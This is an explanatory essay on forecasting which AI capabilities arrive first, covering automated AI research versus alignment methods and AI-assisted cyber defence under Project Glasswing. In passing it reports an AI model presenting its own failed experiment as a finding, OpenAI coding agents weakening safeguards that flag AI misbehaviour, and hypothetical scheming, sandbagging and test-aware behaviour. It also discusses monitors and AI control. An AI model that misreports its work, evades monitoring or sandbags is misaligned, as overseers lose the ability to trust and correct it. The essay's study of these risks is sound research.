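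"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated the probability that various occupations could be computerised. Telemarketers and tax preparers were at the top with 99%. Restaurant cooks had 96%, waiters 94% and roofers 90%. Near the bottom were mathematicians with 4.7%, software application developers with 4.2% and writers with 3.8%.

The top of the ranking has held up fairly well, since selling by telephone and filling in tax forms mostly involve words and numbers. But AI now proves theorems, writes software and produces fluent prose, while roofing and restaurant cooking still need people. This comparison covers only the central tasks of each job. Mathematicians and software developers still have work, and some of it, such as deciding which questions are interesting, may be much harder to automate than proofs and code.

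Frey and Osborne named three obstacles to automation: handling objects in irregular surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. The first should have put roofers among the later jobs to be automated, but their model apparently gave it too little weight. The second made writers and mathematicians look safe, which was the ranking's clearest failure. Creative work is hard for most people, but text contains an enormous number of examples for an AI model to learn from.

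The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the main pattern 25 years earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, making them so efficient that people don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems hard because people are still bad at it.

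Moravec's observation predicts the failure over laundry, and the AI researchers of 2016 could have read it in a book published 28 years earlier. It is less accurate about perception, since AI could transcribe speech and recognise objects in photographs years before it could prove new theorems. Driving combines perception with movement, and Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as already safer than human drivers. The tasks that still lag are mostly skilled manual work in places not set up for robots. Forecasters can therefore be more confident in placing object handling late in the order than in placing perception there.

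Current descriptions of AI follow the same division. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he points out, most actual jobs. In 2016 the surveys could treat "every task" as a single threshold, but by late 2026 only the computer-based part of it was close.

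### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a good machine learning paper about three years before it could prove publishable theorems. The paper is probably easier for a person. But a program can check a proof written in a formal language, and easy checking allows the intensive training that Toner described. Only experts can judge whether a paper's question is worthwhile and its conclusions follow from its experiments, and their opinions are slow and expensive to collect.

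Epoch AI has looked for the same difference in its own office work. It gave models tasks that its employees do regularly and graded the results by the standard it applies to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. One model ran a pilot experiment with a response length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing.

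Epoch AI dropped making basic charts from the evaluation because a model now usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, and the organisation has partly automated that step. Designing a graphic in the house style was still too hard for the same model, which produced a cluttered one even when given many examples. Unlike a basic chart, which is either right or wrong, a well-designed graphic depends on taste.

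The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. So models that look equal on easily graded tests can differ widely on office work, and a forecast of order based only on benchmarks may not apply to office work.

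Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about automated AI research. Most attempts to measure progress towards it use tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved quickly on those tasks. A forecaster who extends those trends to all of AI research will probably expect its automation too early relative to capabilities that do consist of checkable tasks.

A forecast based on ease of checking has also held up. In 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026, the Institute for Progress listed ease of checking among its predictors of early success and named programming and parts of mathematics as promising fields. This was only a modest test, because AI was already good at contest mathematics by then. In July 2025 several models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. According to Quanta Magazine's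 *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but it didn't necessarily mean that AI would do important research, because contest problems have known answers.

Tasks that are easier to check have not always come first. A school essay is harder to check than a proof, yet AI wrote good essays before good proofs because it was trained on so many of them and the standard was low. Companies may also have chosen to work on mathematics and code partly because those fields look impressive or sell well, in which case ease of checking explains only part of the progress there. Ease of checking is most useful for comparing two hard tasks that are both done on a computer and equally attractive to developers.

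### Late dates and shrinking gaps

Forecasts of dates have done badly in the past two years, nearly always by underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected too little. Only company leaders expected too much, and only slightly. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

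Errors like these have little effect on a predicted order, because if everything takes half as long as expected, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. Something similar happened with the 2016 computer-based milestones, although the most distant forecasts were wrong by the largest factor, so the gaps shrank even more.

The forecast date for laundry was too early, while those for mathematics were decades too late, which shows the limit of this argument. Advances such as bigger language models and more computing power brought mathematics forward but evidently did much less for robots' hands. The order of a computer-based capability and a physical one is therefore harder to predict than that of two computer-based ones, because their dates are less strongly correlated.

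### How much weight each kind of forecast deserves

Forecasts of order are most trustworthy when one capability includes the other, or nearly does. Contest mathematics came before research mathematics, as expected. Forecasters asked about each capability separately can still get the order backwards, as the answers about tasks and jobs show, so they should see both thresholds side by side. Even then, they may greatly overestimate the time between them.

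Forecasts that order capabilities by how easily results can be checked deserve moderate trust. Ease of checking explains why theorems came before machine learning papers and basic charts before good design, but the record covers only a few years, and most of the scoring is done by people who already know the results. A forecaster might use it to raise the probability that the easier-to-check task comes first from 50% to about 70%, and higher if that task also has more data to learn from.

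Forecasts of order based on how hard people find a task have been unreliable, even when the predicted gap was large, as when researchers in 2016 put laundry 38 years ahead of research mathematics. If the only reason to expect a protective capability first is that it seems easier for a person, a planner should start from even odds and look for a prerequisite, a difference in how easily someone can check the work, or a physical step that only one side needs.

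## Automated AI research and reliable alignment methods

Within AI research, too, some results are easier to check than others. A researcher trying to make a model train faster can often measure the improvement the same day. It is harder to check whether a model has become honest, because it may only have learned what testers look for.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and another in which safe access to better AI speeds up the work of handling it safely. Carlsmith is most frightened by futures in which the first loop runs fast while safety work still depends on people, who are few and slow. Those people would run out of time unless little safety work remained or companies held back on AI development.

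### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner has forecast which side of AI research will speed up first, without forecasting any dates. The threshold is a tenfold speed-up, where a field with AI's help makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten with today's tools. AI need not do all the work to reach it. Wehner chose this threshold arbitrarily and expects roughly the same conclusions for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold.

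Two imagined futures show why the order matters. In the first, capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030, and AI advances in one year about as far as it did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research depends on new ideas that are hard to test, so it doesn't speed up much until 2032. In the second, safety research speeds up in 2030, while a shortage of computing power holds capabilities research back until 2032. By then researchers have solved the key safety problems.

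To judge which future is more likely, Wehner rated ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors. An area rates highly if its tasks are short, if it needs engineering more than new insight, if AI has plenty of data to learn from, and if researchers get clear feedback. It also rates highly if it needs little computing power, if companies stand to gain from automating it, and if a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers, would have little reason to sabotage it. Wehner skimmed papers from each area and also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings, which count three fifths as much as Wehner's own. Each area's final score is a weighted average of its seven ratings.

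| Side | Research area | What the work involves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could do serious harm | 5.93 |
| Safety | AI control | Limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do | 5.78 |
| Safety | Interpretability | Finding out what happens inside a model | 5.53 |
| Safety | Scalable oversight | Checking work that people can't easily judge unaided | 4.76 |
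| Safety | Alignment theory | Working out in principle what would make AI safe | 4.04 |
| Capabilities | Agent scaffolding | Writing the software that lets a model use tools | 7.35 |
| Capabilities | Efficiency | Training and running models with less computing | 7.09 |
| Capabilities | Data | Generating and selecting training material | 6.22 |
| Capabilities | Post-training | Refining a model after its main training | 6.21 |
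| Capabilities | Pre-training | Improving the main training itself | 5.37 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. Pre-training is an exception because it needs so much computing power. Alignment theory comes last.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, calls the model highly uncertain and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The results are sensitive to the weights. The model also leaves out how well researchers in each area can work in parallel, where people would remain a bottleneck, and the effects of researchers moving between areas.

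### Recalculating the forecast

The published ratings make it possible to calculate how much each factor contributes to the difference of 1.24 points. A factor's contribution is its capabilities average minus its safety average, multiplied by its weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights. Feedback quality contributes 2.5 × (7.50 − 3.43) / 8.6 = 1.18 points.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the difference |
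|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Incentive for companies | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |

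Feedback quality accounts for 95% of the difference. The other six factors nearly cancel out because safety research depends much less on computing power, which offsets almost everything else that favours capabilities research. If feedback had no weight, capabilities would lead by only 0.08.

Computing power is the only factor that favours safety, so raising its weight is the only change to a single weight that can reverse the order. Before dividing by the sum of the weights, the other six factors favour capabilities by 19.72. Each unit of weight on computing power reduces that lead by 3.624, so the two sides are level when its weight is about 5.4 (19.72 / 3.624), instead of the 2.5 that Wehner gave it. Two smaller changes together, a weight of 4 on computing power and 1.25 on feedback, cut the lead to less than 0.02.

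More than doubling a weight is worth considering because a weighted average assumes that good feedback can make up for a shortage of computing power, which may not hold in practice. If a project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, it can never go more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A tenfold speed-up requires that share to be a tenth or less.

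The result therefore depends mostly on one person's guess about two factors. It is also in points on a rating scale, so anyone using it in the formula for the probability of an order must first guess how many years a point is worth. Feedback quality is largely the same thing as ease of checking, so the model adds little independent evidence to the rule of thumb that the more easily checked capability comes first about 70% of the time.

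### How people could check alignment research

Carlsmith examines the feedback problem by dividing research into three kinds. In number-driven work, which is common in capabilities research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved, such as the computing power a model needs to reach a given score. In experimental work, which he calls normal science, researchers ask questions such as whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new results it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people have strong, well-established ways of checking it. In conceptual work, experiments and proofs settle little, so people have to rely on thinking the matter through. His examples include philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where experts have a poor record of reaching agreement.

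Much alignment research is experimental. For instance, a team can train a model to hide something and see whether a new technique finds it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work, since people have long experience judging experiments. He is more worried about conceptual work, which might include deciding whether a technique that works on today's models would still work on one clever enough to deceive its testers.

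People can judge research directly or judge the process that produced it. To judge it directly, they can read it themselves or get help from other AI systems. Carlsmith thinks such help probably has limits, and finds it hard to imagine ordinary gig workers using it to assess new research in string theory. To judge the process, people can test an AI on tasks whose answers they know, study how its behaviour carries over to tasks whose answers they don't know, and look inside it for signs of deception. Carlsmith thinks behavioural tests could be very powerful if the AI isn't scheming, even when nobody understands its internal workings.

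His plan is to automate experimental alignment research first and use the results to make conceptual research easier to check. His milestone is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because the superintelligence could do the research too, and he expects it to be much easier. People could still supervise the AI by reading its work as it appeared and stepping in when they saw a problem.

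This argument also affects which order is likely. If people can't find reliable alignment methods for very capable systems without a great deal of AI labour, automated research of some kind has to come first. The AI that did this work could probably do most capabilities research too. Planners would then have little chance of getting the alignment methods first. They would do better to ask whether the first AI able to do this research is safe enough to help, and how quickly it could develop the missing methods.

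Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor feedback slows other fields too. Companies want to automate all kinds of work that is hard to judge, including parts of capabilities research, so they have commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he warns that mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and that the solutions may arrive too late if AI improves rapidly.

Scheming removes most of this reassurance. An AI that wanted power might do honest work on making models faster and poor work on making them safe. It might also deliberately hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging, and checking its papers would not reveal what it left out. Carlsmith sees three ways around this: scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get good research even from a schemer. He finds the third option frightening.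 Even with a trustworthy AI, a company could fail by giving alignment too little time, computing power or staff.

### Preparing before AI can do the research

Marius Hobbhahn, in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, argues that people needn't wait for an AI that can do a researcher's whole job before they start automating safety work. He distinguishes automating a pipeline, in which AI repeats steps that people have designed, from automating research, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. When he wrote, he thought AI could already take over many pipelines but was much more sceptical that it could do research.

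One example is a monitor, an AI that watches another AI for bad behaviour. Before a new model is ready, a safety team can prepare tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches or deliberately underperform. As soon as the model passes, the team can start using it as a monitor, much as a code editor improves when its maker plugs in a better model. Hobbhahn wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, with a head start of months or years over other uses.

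He rejects the simpler plan of building an AGI and asking it to solve alignment. The developers would need a reason to trust it, "solve alignment" is too vague, and people who hadn't thought hard about the subject might not recognise a good answer. Some preparations, including physical security and changes in how a company's staff behave, would also take months however clever the AI was.

The order of advances also matters within safety research. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so Hobbhahn wants ways to measure or reduce that awareness before anyone relies on alignment tests. This early work is useful whichever side of AI research speeds up first, so his argument depends less on Wehner's weights. The weakness of his argument is that many of the pipelines he describes find bad behaviour without correcting it.

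### If one advance speeds up both

Wehner mentions that a general advance in AI could speed up every research area at nearly the same time. For example, a model that plans better experiments could plan them for capabilities or alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives a similar reason for building an automated AI researcher, which is that the same system could work on safety or alignment.

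Speeding up capabilities and safety research equally would leave the order unchanged but shorten the gap. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI too capable for existing safety methods is three years away and adequate methods are five years away. If both kinds of research go ten times as fast, the dangerous system arrives after 3.6 months and the methods after 6. The gap shrinks from two years to about ten weeks, so a three-month pause in capabilities research would be long enough for the methods to arrive first.

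That calculation assumes everything speeds up. If outside experts need six months to check the methods no matter how fast AI produces them, the gap is more than eight months. A simultaneous speed-up therefore helps most if people already know how to check the results.

### How close AI is to automating its own research

By September 2026, OpenAI believed it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 days of work for every day of work done by a person. Measured by working time, AI was therefore already doing about three quarters of the research. But people still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

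In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone.

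Choosing experiments looked harder to automate than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately from coding on eight research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments on one chip for up to 40 hours. The study compared the model with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10 to reach the same score, the model was twice as efficient.

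Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have not accelerated, doubling about every 14.6 months. So AI has become very good at reaching an expert's answer sooner, on tasks with fast feedback and results that are easy to verify.

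These results weaken the case for giving computing power a weight above 5.4 in Wehner's model. An AI that learns twice as much from each hour of computing eases the limit that was expected to slow capabilities research. There is also evidence from inside Anthropic, whose research METR investigated with unusual access to internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

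Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also found that much of that evidence could support more than one interpretation.

It was still enough to change the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect AI to make a leading company's human researchers obsolete during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also say that companies are not on track to align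 AI that capable.

AI still lags at work that needs judgement. METR staff tested this in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to alignment research. In Wehner's ratings, dangerous capability evaluations were the safety area easiest to speed up, and Hobbhahn thought AI might build good evaluations at least a generation before it could automate AI research. The evaluation-design result counts against both views, although inventing an evaluation that experts find useful is harder than producing variations on an existing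 one.

### AI systems doing alignment research

Several experiments in 2026 had AI work on alignment problems. The most striking result came from Anthropic's alignment team in April, on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. This stands in for people having to train systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes. For example, if a strong model gets 60% of questions right after training on a weak model's answers and 80% after training on the correct ones, a method that closes half the gap brings it to 70%.

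The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days and sharing their findings, closed 97% for about $18,000. The experiment covered a single problem, and a numerical score for measuring progress on it had been set before the agents started.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers a broader task. The agents had to propose training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. The best methods reduced the behaviours significantly. Public tests already existed for all ten, so the agents could see whether each attempt had worked.

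AI does much worse at deciding which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for safety experiments. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final 92 pairs included only judgements they were strongly confident in. Human researchers agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, chance could easily move a score by five points, so the model is clearly behind people and may be only slightly better than guessing.

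Models' poor judgement about ideas slows capabilities research as well as alignment. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This weakness probably slows alignment more, because capabilities researchers more often have a clear measurement, which lets them try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the one that works.

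The experiments suggest a different dividing line from Wehner's, between measurable and conceptual work. AI is speeding up measurable work in capabilities and alignment research at about the same time, while its help with conceptual work is coming later in both. Capabilities research has the advantage because more of it is measurable.

### Faster research and reliable methods

An AI that improves ten safety scores in a week has sped up alignment research but hasn't necessarily produced a reliable method. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of bad behaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very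 different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

Some alignment training carries over to new situations. However, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An automated researcher whose only goal was a higher test score would have had no reason to prefer the better method, so someone has to hold back an audit that the AI can't train for and make sure it covers the situations that matter.

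The evidence that a system is safe is weaker still. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Safety that depends on limited capability will disappear as faster AI research makes models more capable.

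Agents can also damage the tools people use to supervise them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. OpenAI has responded to the year's incidents by assigning more people to the problem, and its researchers' work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The company still says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

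### Which threshold is closer

Automated AI research looks considerably closer than reliable alignment methods, and the chance that it comes first is probably about 90%. AI already completes nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks without help, and it chooses experiments more efficiently than experts when results are easy to check. Some forecasters expect it to handle the rest of the research process within about a year. For alignment methods to come first, researchers would have to find ones that work in unfamiliar situations and gather the kind of evidence that METR found missing in October. If they need automated research to do either, automated research will almost certainly come first.

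The estimate isn't higher because the last part of AI research may be the slowest to automate. Models still choose poorly among research ideas, and AI might do most of the coding and experiments for years while people make the important decisions. Governments or companies could also deliberately slow capabilities research. The forecasters who now expect 2027 were badly surprised by the evidence from Anthropic, and progress could turn out to be slower than they now expect.

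Wehner's question has a less certain answer because it compares two speed-ups and doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. The experiments on weak-to-strong supervision and on the ten alignment failures suggest that parts of safety research could speed up as early as capabilities research. Capabilities research seems about 75% likely to reach a tenfold speed-up first. Measurable safety work might lag by only a few months, and alignment theory by much longer. Reserving computing power or early access to new models for safety work could shorten the lag.

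## Cyber attack and cyber defence

In software security, a company has already given defenders early use of a new model, and there are now several months of figures on how much it helped. Attack and defence are hard to separate because both begin with finding a flaw. A model that can search a million lines of code is as useful to a gang extorting a hospital as it is to the hospital's software supplier. For any one flaw, the outcome depends on whether an attacker breaks in through it before a defender installs a repair on the machine.

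### What happens when both sides search harder

Making software flaws easier to find could help either attackers or defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws. In these models, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

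An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw they find. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

When p is small, neither side finds many flaws. When p is about a half, the attacker finds several flaws, and the defender has probably missed some of them. When p is close to 1, the attacker finds nearly all the flaws, but the defender has already repaired them. The last column of the table gives the attacker's chances if the defender repairs only nine in ten of the flaws it finds.

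| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in, complete repair | Attacker gets in, nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

Leaving one flaw in ten unrepaired makes almost no difference to the attacker's chance of success while searching is poor, but makes success about seven times as likely once searching is very good. Making flaws easier to find therefore favours the defender only if repairs keep up. Two sides that use similar models will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender only if they repair them quickly.

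### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing because, according to the project's first progress report, no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic also offered the organisations up to $100 million in credits to search for software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

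In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on several tests and GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. In response, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws from building exploits, which are working methods of using a known flaw to break in. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen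 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some comparisons that had made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on searches had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl's code, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

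This means that models anyone could use had probably crossed the discovery threshold before April 2026. Early access mainly gave the selected defenders the ability to prove that a flaw was real and dangerous. That is still valuable to a volunteer maintainer with fifty reports to read, but Anthropic could not give defenders a head start on finding flaws, because attackers could already do that in part.

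Two gaps in the testing make Mythos Preview's real effect harder to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that the model could break into weakly protected systems, but had yet to test it on networks with active monitoring and people responding to attacks. Only one of the tests that Epoch AI combined is specifically about defence. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. That is a good measure of how fast AI is improving at attack, but there is no equally good measure for repair.

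### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 repairs

Glasswing's partners mostly search their own code, so they can also repair it. Open-source software is a harder test because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects but depended on other people to repair them. The table gives Anthropic's figures for 22 May 2026.

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model suspected a flaw | 23,019 |
| The model rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
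| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a high or critical flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

The model was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, though it overrated almost a third of the real ones. Most of the delay came at the steps that needed people. They had checked only 28% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and maintainers had repaired one in seven of those they knew about. (The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them, so the last two rows don't follow strictly from the ones above.)

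Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers conventionally have to make repairs. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so the company probably missed some repairs. The model was also adding work to an already overloaded system.

Later figures show that the first reason, the 90-day window, can't have been the main explanation. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 281 projects 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November it knew of 629. Even if all 629 were repairs of flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports, or 61%, would still have had no known repair after more than five months. Some of the 967 may have been duplicates or mistakes, and some of the flaws may have been repaired without an announcement.

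The number of repairs to count is also disputed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that a separate ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed on 2 November. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found 202 in early September, so VulnCheck could point to only 15 new fixes in two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found some of it justified and some based on a misreading. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and repair quietly. The open-source figures therefore cover the part of the programme where repair was likely to be slowest.

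### How the backlog grows

If there are B₀ unrepaired reports at the start, d new reports a day and r repairs a day, the backlog after t days is

B = B₀ + (d − r)t.

On 22 May the backlog was 1,596 − 97 = 1,499 reports. Over the next 164 days Anthropic sent about 3,490 more, or 21 a day, and learned of 532 repairs, or about three a day. The backlog grew by 18 a day, to 4,458. If the company had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed almost four years to repair the rest. To keep the backlog from growing during those 164 days, they would have had to work between six and seven times as fast.

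A better model makes the backlog grow faster unless something else changes. If reports doubled while repairs stayed at three a day, the backlog would grow by about 39 flaws a day instead of 18.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on a more reassuring figure Anthropic gave in May, an average of two weeks to repair a high or critical flaw. If maintainers repaired every report that fast, 21 new reports a day would leave only about 300 open at any time. The average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers did repair, and minor flaws may wait much longer. Anyone planning around repair times needs to know what share of flaws remain unrepaired after 90 days.

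There is also a backlog of candidates waiting to be checked before they are reported. Reviewers had checked 5,008 by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, according to EconoTimes, which is about 20 a day. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years. In October Anthropic started offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up, and described its own capacity to check findings as the bottleneck. VulnCheck objects that this service moves the checking onto maintainers. If it does, Anthropic's backlog will shrink while the maintainers' grows, and users will be no safer until somebody fixes the flaws.

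The danger from the backlog depends on how many of its flaws attackers find for themselves. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic. The same proportion of the 4,458 unrepaired reports would be about 20 flaws. This estimate is crude. It could be too high, because attackers can read about published flaws but must discover these themselves, or too low, because an unrepaired flaw is easier to use once attackers know about it. One flaw in a widely used program could also do more harm than the other 19 together.

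### Differential access

Before Glasswing existed, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped write a 2025 report that proposed something very similar. It coined the term *differential access* for a strategy of shifting the balance in cyber security towards defence by shaping who can use advanced AI. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, the think tank where Kraprayoon works, describes Glasswing as a programme of this kind. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) stress that "differential" refers to the difference between attackers and defenders. The two ways to increase that difference are to keep a model away from attackers and to help defenders use it.

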